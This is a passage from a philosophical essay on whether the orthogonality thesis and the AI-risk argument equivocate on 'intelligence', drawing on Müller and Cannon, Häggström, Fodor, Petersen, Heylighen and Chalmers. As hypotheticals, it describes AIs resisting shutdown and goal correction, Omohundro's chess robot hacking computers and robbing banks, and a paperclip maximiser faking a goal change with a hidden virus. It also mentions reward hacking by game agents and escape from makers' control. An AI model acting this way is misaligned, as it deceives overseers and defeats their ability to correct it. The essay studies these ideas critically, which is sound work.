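To separate these explanations, a developer would have to train two large models from scratch, one with security material and one without, then give both the same further training in ordinary programming. If the second model learned to attack software almost as well as the first, the case for spillover would be strong. If it stayed near K3's level, most of the released model's skill must have come from what K3 already knew.

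## Does the argument for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

Experiments show that training on mathematics can make a model better at planning, but they don't settle whether broad ability would also affect a system's goals. The classic argument for AI risk rests on the assumption that it need not. Müller and Cannon think this assumption looks safe only because the meaning of "intelligence" changes partway through the argument. They accept each of the two main premises in a different sense of the word, but deny that the premises can be combined.

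### Müller and Cannon's objection

Their reasoning runs as follows.

1. The risk argument has two premises. The singularity claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
2. The singularity claim is plausible if "intelligence" means general intelligence, because Bostrom and others describe superintelligence as something like human ability, only much more of it.
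3. The orthogonality thesis is plausible if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, because a search for effective plans can serve any goal.
4. A word has to keep the same meaning throughout a valid argument. If it means one thing in the singularity claim and another in the orthogonality thesis, it does not follow that superintelligent AI threatens human survival.
5. Using general intelligence throughout makes the orthogonality thesis doubtful. Using instrumental intelligence throughout makes the singularity claim doubtful.

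Müller and Cannon anticipate and rightly reject a defender's possible reply that whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence, since general intelligence includes it. A person with any level of strength might be unable to swim. Triathletes are strong, but they can all swim, because their sport requires more than strength. General intelligence might likewise require more than skill at finding means, and the extra requirement might rule out some goals.

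Müller and Cannon's extra requirement is the ability to reflect on goals. They argue that someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worthwhile and give it up, and that an intellect far beyond the human one should be able to do the same. A defender of orthogonality could say that a machine would be unable to reflect, would not bother, would never revise its goals, or would revise them but not act on the change. Müller and Cannon reply that people do sometimes reflect, change their goals and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can change its goals, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible general intelligence would keep a bad one.

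### Stepping outside the frame

Müller and Cannon doubt that the machine would be dangerous if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument. AlphaGo was better at Go than any human player, but it could consider only positions on a board, not the room around it. They call such a limited range of relevant considerations a "frame", after the frame problem in AI, which is the difficulty of specifying what is relevant in a situation.

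Warnings about AI often involve a machine that has left its frame. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. Omohundro compares it to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, and to stop them permanently if they keep trying. It would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. It would even resist being changed to want to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess.

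The robot has to look at its task from outside to get from chess moves to plugs and banks. Müller and Cannon regard this as a mark of general intelligence and illustrate it with an army. A foot soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, and the problem of fighting and staying alive stays much the same. A general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that a robot "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". Müller and Cannon similarly ask why a machine that can realise this would not also realise that it should reflect on its goals.

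The example of the general supports the opposite conclusion. Giving up a battle to win the war is instrumental reasoning with a wide view, since the general changes a subordinate goal to serve a higher one. Asking whether the war is just is a different activity, and someone could be an excellent general without ever doing it. Omohundro's robot thinks about the plug because being unplugged would affect how many games it wins. Whether chess is worth playing doesn't affect that number, so there is a principled reason for the robot to consider the plug and not the worth of chess.

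A system's frame widens when it learns about the world beyond its task, as language models do from text about electricity, banks and chess tutors. A system can learn this way without being able to evaluate final goals. When Müller and Cannon wrote in 2021, the obvious examples of superhuman AI were game programs such as AlphaZero, which had no such text to learn from.

In theory, an unlimited frame is compatible with a fixed goal. AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, considers every computable environment and never questions its reward. But AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it never has to decide what to ignore. A real machine would have to, and a purely instrumental account of how it would decide is still missing. When readers of the forum LessWrong discussed the paper, Müller, writing as VCM in *All of VCM's Comments + Replies*, said that people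 who picture AI as instrumental intelligence need to give a more detailed account, based on the machines developers are creating and not just on the theory of rational choice.

### What a Go program could think

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved AlphaGo. They say that people who warn about AI expect it to have thoughts such as these:

- It cannot win if someone switches it off.
- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.
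- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

But the same people, according to Müller and Cannon, assume that other thoughts are inaccessible to it:

- Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.
- Stabbing a person hurts them, so it should avoid doing that.
- Killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal.
- Some things are more important than winning at Go.

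Müller and Cannon consider the line between the two lists arbitrary. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. It could mean that the program can consider whether a proposition is true, or that it can also conclude that the proposition is true. A superintelligence could consider anything that people can, including everything on both lists. But it would not necessarily accept every proposition it considered, because intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese.

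Whether the program should accept the ethical propositions depends on what "utility" means in them. If it means how well an outcome serves the program's goal, then killing all humans has a utility of zero when the number of wins stays the same. The claim that its utility is negative is then false, and an intelligent program would reject it. If "utility" means the world's total pleasure minus its suffering, the program might well accept the claim, but it would have no reason to act on it, because its only goal is to win.

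The list of supposedly inaccessible thoughts also mixes facts with judgements about what to do. A program that planned to bribe or threaten people would need to know that stabbing hurts them and that they resent broken promises, or it would predict their behaviour badly. It could know all this without concluding that it should avoid hurting anyone. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, a 2024 reply to Müller and Cannon, Dung explains that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write excellent ethics papers and have no motive to act on their conclusions.

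One LessWrong commenter applied the lists to a human being. Suppose a woman is certain that everyone around her is an unconscious character in a simulation, and that the real human race is in prison and will be tortured forever unless white wins a particular game of Go. She would bribe the other player, do anything to stay alive and seek whatever power might help, and she would not care whether winning by superior play was more honourable. The example shows that a general intelligence can put a game above everything else, but she does so to save people, not because she values Go for its own sake. The commenter chose the story because human readers have human desires, and thought that the designer of an artificial agent could leave out any concern for others.

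### Does instrumental intelligence suffice?

Häggström concludes that both premises of the risk argument need only instrumental intelligence. He can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that could not serve some goal, so he would treat all intelligence, including ethical reasoning, as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample. Another commenter argued that a paperclip maximiser would write a good philosophy essay if doing so got it more paperclips. Such a machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns only performance, and still have paperclips as its only goal.

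This reply gives "intelligence" one meaning throughout, but it makes the orthogonality thesis harder to establish. The thesis is nearly true by definition if instrumental intelligence is just a search for good plans. But if intelligence includes everything a human mind can do, the thesis needs an argument that a system could acquire all those abilities and still have an arbitrary goal. Häggström relies on the claim that an agent will usually protect its current goal, since changing it would tend to make the agent less likely to achieve it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes that claim, and Häggström accepts that certain views about objective morality would defeat much of his reasoning.

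Müller and Cannon suggest that notions of intelligence may lie on a continuum, from strictly instrumental ones to ones that allow unlimited reflection on goals. In the forum discussion, VCM added that a system would need to be fairly general to threaten human survival, and that this degree of generality would exclude orthogonality. The first claim is reasonable, but the examples of the general and the Go program do not show that a system this general could not have bad goals.

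### Fodor's three notions

Fodor made a similar charge in the 2018 forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, arguing that Bostrom's 2014 book uses three notions of intelligence. The first is the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, the second is a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and the third is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Fodor rates how plausible four parts of Bostrom's argument are under each notion.

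| Claim about the machine | Most or all human tasks | Single quantity | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rapidly becomes far more intelligent than people | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| It gains every skill it needs for dominance, such as hacking and persuasion | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| It has an absurd final goal | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
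| It does not change its goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes all four claims likely, so Fodor concludes that Bostrom's argument fails, but several of the ratings are questionable. Fodor thinks rapid self-improvement requires a single quantity, because a collection of separate abilities has no one variable that could grow exponentially. A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Suppose a machine scores 100 in chip design and 50 in programming, and each score rises by a tenth of the other in every round. The scores become 105 and 60 after the first round, and their total grows by 10% every round. Exponential growth therefore doesn't require a single ability, but the abilities must keep improving one another, and Fodor is right that this isn't guaranteed.

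The low rating for dominance through prediction and planning is based on treating these as a narrow skill. But a machine that planned well in a world full of people would have to predict how they would react to arguments, offers and threats, which is a large part of persuasion. The wider the range of situations it plans well in, the more of the other skills it must have.

Fodor rates absurd goals as highly unlikely, which raises the same issue as Müller and Cannon's objection. Human cognitive abilities include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own desires, and Fodor finds it extraordinarily unlikely that an agent proficient at all of them would see no reason to pursue anything but paperclips. The same commenter answered that some people who understand literature deeply, reason well about ethics and get on easily with others still want terrible things. Fodor and the commenter are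 now disagreeing about what goals a broadly capable mind would have, rather than about what "intelligence" means.

### The instrumentality thesis

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, object to the instrumental definition itself. They call this the "instrumentality thesis", the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and find it in the work of Russell, Legg and Hutter, and Bostrom. In their view, "intelligence" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health", so any definition of it reflects a choice about what is valuable. Researchers could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence.

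This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the instrumental definition as neutral or inevitable. But Bostrom chose it because he considered it the most relevant to predicting what different systems would do. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be extremely good at planning. Someone who reserves the word "intelligent" for agents with sensible goals could refuse to apply it to him, but his plans would be just as effective.

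The definition could still matter because it could influence what developers build. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that a purely instrumental view of intelligence could lead to agents that pursue their designers' goals and cannot question them. They contrast this with a future in which machines could dissent from the goals people give them. If developers build only the unquestioning kind, the orthogonality thesis may describe real machines partly because of that choice. A machine capable of dissent might refuse a harmful order, but it might also refuse a correction, so its safety would depend on how good its judgement was.

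### The argument without the word

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to restate the argument without the word "intelligence".

1. People may build a system whose abilities are broad enough that they could not reliably stop or correct it.
2. Abilities that broad do not guarantee safe goals, meaning goals that the system would pursue without doing people serious harm.
3. People may therefore build a system that they could not reliably stop and that would do them serious harm.

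Premise 2 is about the same abilities as premise 1, so no term changes its meaning. Premise 1 is also weaker than the singularity claim. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that most people who worry about superintelligence think only that it could escape human control, not that it definitely would. VCM agreed that the paper had meant "definitely" and that the argument might not require this. Premise 1 also doesn't require superhuman performance in virtually all domains. Some writers think a few specific skills would be enough.

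Premise 2 is much weaker than the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Tarsney states the orthogonality thesis in nearly the same form as premise 2, saying that great skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goals. Müller and Cannon considered a version of the argument in which a machine has moral insight but no motivation to act on it. They thought this version needed substantial support, but noted that it would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. I think not needing the thesis counts in this version's favour. A critic who rejects premise 2 has to explain what would guarantee safe goals, and human beings are evidence against any such guarantee. One commenter contrasted Andrew Wiles, who set out to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, with Hitler. Both had general intelligence and could reflect on their goals.

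The charge of ambiguity therefore applies to the two-premise argument that Müller and Cannon wrote down but not to the restated one. Their version also leaves out alignment difficulty and instrumental convergence, both of which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) includes in its account of the usual scenario. The restated argument still needs something like instrumental convergence, because a system with an odd goal might pursue it harmlessly. Thorstad's doubts about whether agents would seek power to a disastrous degree therefore apply to premise 2.

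### How likely are bad goals?

The restated argument concludes only that a disaster is possible. How much anyone should worry depends on its probability:

$$P(B\text{ and }U)=P(B)\times P(U\mid B).$$

$B$ means that people build a system too capable to stop reliably, and $U$ means that its goals are unsafe. As an invented example, suppose that $P(B)$ is 40%. If a quarter of such systems would have unsafe goals, the risk is 10%. If broad ability usually brought good goals, so that only one such system in a hundred had unsafe ones, the risk would be 0.4%. Much of Müller and Cannon's objection still stands as a reason to doubt high estimates of $P(U\mid B)$.

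The orthogonality thesis can't supply that estimate. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal in any environment. On the weak version, each such pair is compatible in at least one environment. The weak version is easier to defend, but those environments may be nothing like the ones in which companies train and use AI.

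The way a system acquires broad ability could also affect its goals. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features of a situation may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, a system with broad abilities would probably have developed some moral sensitivity while acquiring them, and removing it might damage its other abilities. A bad superintelligence would then be less likely but still possible, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

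Dung offers evidence on the other side from reinforcement learning, where developers can train a system to maximise almost any reward, including a badly specified one. Some video-game programs have learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also produce a system that solves a broad range of complex real-world problems. The game programs can't settle this, because they are as confined to a single frame as AlphaGo was.

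## Would a general intelligence understand and adopt human goals?

A system that could solve a broad range of real-world problems would have to deal with people, and it could hardly do that without learning what they want. Whether it would come to want the same things is less clear. That depends on whether the system would know what people want, whether it would reflect on its own final goals, and whether reflection would change them.

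### Understanding what people want

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks that many stories about AI disasters make the machine implausibly stupid. In a public debate against Stuart Russell, she discussed a machine that, when asked to fix climate change, decides to eliminate humans because they are the source of the carbon emissions. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* quotes her objection that a machine "smarter than humans in all respects" could not also lack the common sense to see why people made the request. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she likewise said it would be a mistake to call a machine's intelligence superhuman if it burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task.

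Simple machines can misinterpret what people want. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the machine started driving backwards. A far more intelligent vacuum cleaner would know that its owner wanted it to avoid the furniture, but it would still drive backwards if its goal were speed without front-bumper collisions.

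The usual reply to Mitchell is that a machine can understand a wish without wanting to fulfil it. The reply is correct, but how much it matters depends on the machine's goal. A machine whose goal is to carry out instructions as they were meant fails at that goal when it misreads one, and greater intelligence should make misreadings rarer. But if its goal is to lower the measured amount of carbon dioxide in the air, it could know that its makers would be horrified by its plan and treat their horror only as a reason to expect resistance.

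Developers may be able to use a system's own understanding to specify its goals. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* points out that early writers on AI risk expected a system to improve too suddenly for anyone to intervene. Developers would then have had to set its goals before it understood anything, by defining a word like "happiness" in code. Deep networks learn more gradually. Developers can pause training once a model knows a lot about human values but is not yet dangerous, and then direct it towards a concept it already has. They could state the goal in ordinary language, or find the internal activity that represents human flourishing and make that what the system values.

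These plans would produce only a rough match with human values, and further learning might undo it, but they weaken the argument that knowledge does nothing to make a system safe. Richard Loosemore, who appears to have coined the phrase "dumb superintelligence", took a similar middle position. He argued that a machine would not automatically do what people mean, but that a developer could plausibly design one to infer people's intentions and check with them before acting against those intentions.

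### Why an agent would usually keep its goal

If the developers give a system the wrong goal, it might correct the mistake by reflecting on its goals. Häggström expects a superintelligence to reflect constantly on its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He is less sure that it would reflect on its final goals. People seem to question their lives more than other animals do, which may hint that a more intelligent mind would do so even more often, but Häggström admits that this is a wild extrapolation. Whether a system reflects on its final goals may depend on how its developers design it.

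An agent that did reflect on its final goal would need a standard for comparing it with the alternatives. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips while it is deciding, so it compares the options by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its current goal usually leads to more.

This reasoning assumes that the agent judges the future by its present values. A commenter in a forum discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* distinguishes two quantities that an agent could try to maximise:

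$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ is how the agent values states now, and $V_t$ is how it will value them at time $t$. Suppose a machine can make 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, or make them for one day and then switch to preserving ecosystems. Under the left-hand sum, keeping the goal is worth 100,000 and switching is worth 1,000. Under the right-hand sum, the machine would do best to adopt a goal that is always satisfied, such as wanting the moon to exist, and give it an enormous value.

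In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of the changes and judges them by its current utility function. "Harmless" means that the agent won't escape its designers' control by switching to an easier goal. The same property is a problem if the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, because the agent will protect it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise proves that its self-modifying agent will not choose to change its utility function. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving desires even when those desires are selected at random.

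Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute part of this in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all through the first day without pressing it. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting any of her goals. She doesn't seem to act irrationally at any point.

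A critic in the forum discussion answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants the wall to be blue, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to achieving it. The disagreement reflects an older one in philosophy. On one view, rationality forbids only the combination of having an end, believing that some means to it is necessary, and not intending that means. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains, a person can escape that combination by intending the means, dropping the end or dropping the belief.

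The critic is right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue whatever it may want later. Such an agent can see on the first day that not pressing the button will leave the wall unfinished. But an agent whose goals are more like plans, which matter only while it has them, could drop the goal without making a mistake. Southan says the paper denies only that instrumental rationality by itself requires an agent to preserve its goals. It does not predict that AI systems will abandon them. Developers might well build agents that judge the future by their present values, and those agents would resist changes to their goals.

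### When changing a goal pays

Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may have reason to give that goal up. Bostrom lists four such reasons: the agent may want others to trust it, others may have preferences about its goals, it may have a final goal about what kind of agent to be, or a rarely used part of its goal may take too many resources to store. He gives the example of a person who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake but not yet doing so.

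In a more dramatic example from Häggström, a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and can read its goal in its source code. The AI orders the maximiser to adopt the same goal as its own. If the maximiser refuses, the AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip the AI comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximiser concludes that obeying leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal.

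The maximiser changes its final goal without concluding that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. A captor who wanted thumbtacks could have used the same method to make it adopt thumbtack production as its goal. The example also depends on the maximiser's theory of rational choice. It works if the maximiser looks only at what each choice would cause, or only at what it would be evidence for. Häggström thinks that it fails under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail. A blackmailer has little reason to threaten an agent known never to give in.

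Häggström had studied such cases with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They identify three conditions that usually have to hold before an agent will change its goal. The agent must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal. In their main story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. A promise to look after them would not be credible, because the maximiser would break it once it had nothing to fear. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change.

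In this story a machine adopts human goals for purely selfish reasons, and only because people can switch it off. The change is real, so the machine still cares about people after it becomes strong enough to ignore them. However, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström accept that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change. The machine would also serve its original goal better if it faked the change, perhaps by hiding a virus that later restores that goal. The programmers can rely on the bargain only if they are better at inspecting the machine's goals than it is at disguising them.

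A series of sensible changes can also end in disaster for the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a stronger agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. The invented numbers below show how this could happen.

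| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by original paperclip goal | Value by shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Alliance | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| War with the third agent | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Giving in to the third agent | 0 | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The former paperclip maximiser now judges by the shared goal, so it gives in. Each change was an improvement by the goal it had at the time, but it ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this if its first change had included a refusal to make any later change that would be a loss by its original goal. An agent that judges changes by its present goal can therefore still end up with goals far from its original ones, at least in a world with powerful rivals.

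### Can reason alone change what an agent wants?

None of the agents in these cases changes its goal because it has discovered that another goal is morally better. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a discovery could move an agent. David Hume held that belief can't motivate action without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth, including any truths about ethics, without caring about people. The tradition that began with Immanuel Kant looks for ethics in reason itself. Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in that tradition, argues that any agent that tries to act on a consistent policy is thereby committed to acting ethically. Allan Gibbard objected that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be perfectly consistent.

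Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, is not enough to settle the matter. Häggström argues that a superintelligence would be sure to act morally only if three claims were all true:

- There is an objectively true morality (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is (Häggström calls this moral cognitivism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will be compelled to act on it (moral internalism).

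Without the last claim, a paperclip maximiser could know that killing people is wrong without that knowledge affecting what it does. Häggström calls the combination of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it but gives it some probability. If it is true, it undermines his answer to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who had asked why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched goals for that reason had never really been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal such as making paperclips.

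A machine that adopted the correct moral goals might still not adopt human goals, and it might be bad for people. If the true morality required it to create as much pleasure as possible, it would have a reason to replace human brains with matter arranged to produce pleasure more efficiently. Häggström cites a compromise that Bostrom once proposed, in which almost the whole accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and people would keep the Milky Way.

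Bostrom thinks orthogonality can hold even if Hume was wrong. Moral beliefs might motivate an agent, but a stronger desire for paperclips might outweigh them. A highly intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. He adds that even if everyone who fully grasped the moral facts would act on them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

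The suggestion about a stronger desire is the most useful of these for the risk argument. A missing faculty fits badly with Bostrom's later definition of superintelligence, which requires the machine to exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, and ethics is surely one of those. He could treat ethics as one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows, but then he would be describing a mind with a specific gap. An overriding desire doesn't require such a gap, since people often believe they ought to do something and then do what they want instead.

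### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethics from intelligence without assuming that moral truths exist. The argument starts from how hard it is to specify a goal. Even for "maximise paperclips", a programmer would have to say whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether something is still a paperclip if no one is left with any paper to clip. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

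*Machines learning values* (2020) returns to what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, which seems to rule out learning a final goal. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, the reason seems to come from some deeper goal, which was the final one all along. If it changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine has learned nothing. The proposed solution is to seek coherence. An agent can make a vague goal more precise by looking for the version that best fits its other goals and its beliefs about the world, without letting any one of them override the rest.

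Petersen then argues that coherence extends beyond a single agent. Software can copy, split and merge, so there may be no fact about which later program is the same agent as the one making plans now. The programs are connected by a shared goal that they carry forward. A machine that expects its successors to serve its purposes should see that it is a successor of the people who made it, and should look to their purposes to work out its own. Those people are connected to others in the same way. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning is plausibly just the process of making everyone's goals cohere.

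The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from successors back to predecessors. An agent that judges the future by its present goal has a reason to make its successors share that goal, but no reason to restore a goal that came before it. The reformed paperclip maximiser in Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström's story uses a lot of computing power to ensure that its earlier goal never comes back. Petersen's argument works better for a machine that is still unsure what its goal is, because its makers' intentions are then good evidence of what that goal is. A developer who wants a machine to defer to people therefore has some reason to leave it uncertain about its goal.

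Petersen also challenges Bostrom's use of Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined such a person, called Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that she will care about the pain when Tuesday comes and try to cancel, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there, even though she will know their plans on the day. Petersen concludes that someone who has to plan against her future self in this way is not a good planner. This shows that some strange goals are self-defeating, but a machine with the constant goal of making paperclips would not have this conflict.

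Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because the argument depends on several plausible claims all being true. Six independent claims, each with an 82% chance of being true, would give the same figure. Petersen allows an exception for a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of metal. If such a goal could drive a superintelligence, people would "still be in serious trouble".

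### Do trained systems inherit human values?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen raises an objection based on biology instead of moral philosophy. He argues that intelligence and values evolved together. Natural selection alone would correct an animal's mistake of eating poisonous berries by killing the animal, so evolution supplied an internal substitute, a bitter taste that makes the animal spit the berry out. Perception similarly picks out food and danger and largely ignores the rest.

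Heylighen thinks that any mind would need something similar, because of the frame problem. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess player faces about $4\times10^{88}$ sequences of moves, far too many for any computer to check. The real world offers many more possibilities. Values make thinking manageable by marking what deserves attention. Heylighen argues that a machine that considered everything before consulting a separate goal would never finish.

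AlphaZero is a counterexample to the strongest version of this argument. It looks at only a tiny fraction of possible games, and it learned what to ignore by training to win, with no evolved needs or human values. An intelligent system needs some way of judging relevance, but a single goal can provide one, at least in chess. Heylighen could reasonably answer that chess has fixed rules and that a single goal has not yet produced good judgement about the whole world.

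Mitchell makes a related argument in Quanta Magazine that human intelligence is closely tied to our goals, our sense of self and our culture, so a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop its goals through a social upbringing instead of having them inserted. Bostrom would reply that human beings are too similar to show what minds in general could be like. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains were nearly identical. Human intelligence is better evidence about machines that learn from people than about every machine someone could build.

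Heylighen's case against orthogonality for language models depends on the fact that they learn from people. He argues that a program that never has to keep itself alive has only acquired preferences, with no evolved values and no drive to dominate anyone. But a model trained on human writing also absorbs the writers' values. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will choose "morally wrong" over "a type of motor sport". Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will look for suitable materials and machines and will not propose using human flesh, because no sensible author would.

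This addresses the gap between understanding and wanting better than Mitchell's objection in the debate does. When a model acts by writing the next plausible step, its knowledge of what a decent person would do helps determine what it does. It does not list every effective plan and then use a separate goal to pick one.

But what is plausible depends on the context. Human writing includes crime novels, propaganda and the confessions of murderers, and a model that predicts text well must be able to continue those too. If a story's narrator is a poisoner, the likely next step may be to buy poison. Heylighen accepts that models need guardrails against harmful requests, and that training a model to maximise a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes. He expects such a model to be too inflexible to threaten humanity. But developers routinely apply reinforcement learning to models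 already trained on text. Learning from human text makes human-like goals much more likely than they would be in a mind drawn at random from all possible minds, but the reinforcement learning may not preserve every value the model absorbed.

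## Does danger require general intelligence, or only certain skills?

A system with bad goals does little harm if it can't act on them effectively. The classic argument assumes a machine more intelligent than people at virtually everything, which leaves it open to the objection that intelligence is not one quantity. Several writers have restated the argument in terms of particular skills. The objection is much weaker against these versions, but each still assumes that certain abilities occur together in the same system.

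### A skill that improves itself

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) first sets out Good's intelligence explosion on the assumption that one measure of intelligence applies to every system. He then drops this assumption and replaces intelligence with two capacities. One, $G$, is self-amplifying, meaning systems with more of it can build systems with even more. Chalmers suggests programming ability as an example. The other, $H$, is something people care about, such as the ability to do science or make weapons.

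Let $G(x)$ be how much of the capacity a system $x$ has, and $G'(x)$ the most that any system built by $x$ could have. For $G$ to be self-amplifying, people must be able to build a machine that exceeds them in $G$. From then on, whenever one machine in the chain has some multiple of another's $G$, its $G'$ must be larger by at least the same multiple. If the first machine has $\delta$ times our programming ability, the machine after $n$ generations has

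$$G_n\ge\delta^n G_0,$$

where $G_0$ is our own level. With gains of 10% per generation, programming ability would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Chalmers requires only a looser link between $G$ and $H$, in which enough growth in $G$ will eventually produce any given level of $H$. If a dangerous level of weapons research required a thousandfold increase in programming ability, it would arrive after 73 generations instead of 49. The link also has to hold only within one type of system, so weak correlations among people, or among today's models, would not refute the argument. It could even be indirect, since a machine that programs brilliantly but knows no biology might build another that knows biology.

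Chalmers names several things that would stop an intelligence explosion. Returns could diminish until growth levelled off. Programming ability could improve quickly while scientific and social skills did not. Machines could also have the capacity to continue the explosion but not use it, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, or a decision by people or the machines themselves. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely obstacle. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on assumptions about growth that they have not adequately supported.

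The argument still needs a unit of measurement if it is about programming ability instead of intelligence. Scores of 10, 100 and 1,000 become 1, 2 and 3 on a logarithmic scale, so two tenfold gains become a doubling and then a 50% increase. Chalmers concedes that almost any measure on which the argument works can be rescaled so that it fails, and he asks for a measure that fits our intuitive judgements.

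### Skills that bring power

Bostrom's 2014 book lists six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. As *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* explains, Bostrom expects a machine that surpasses human intelligence to develop these soon afterwards, escape its makers' constraints, and probably become impossible for any power on Earth to stop.

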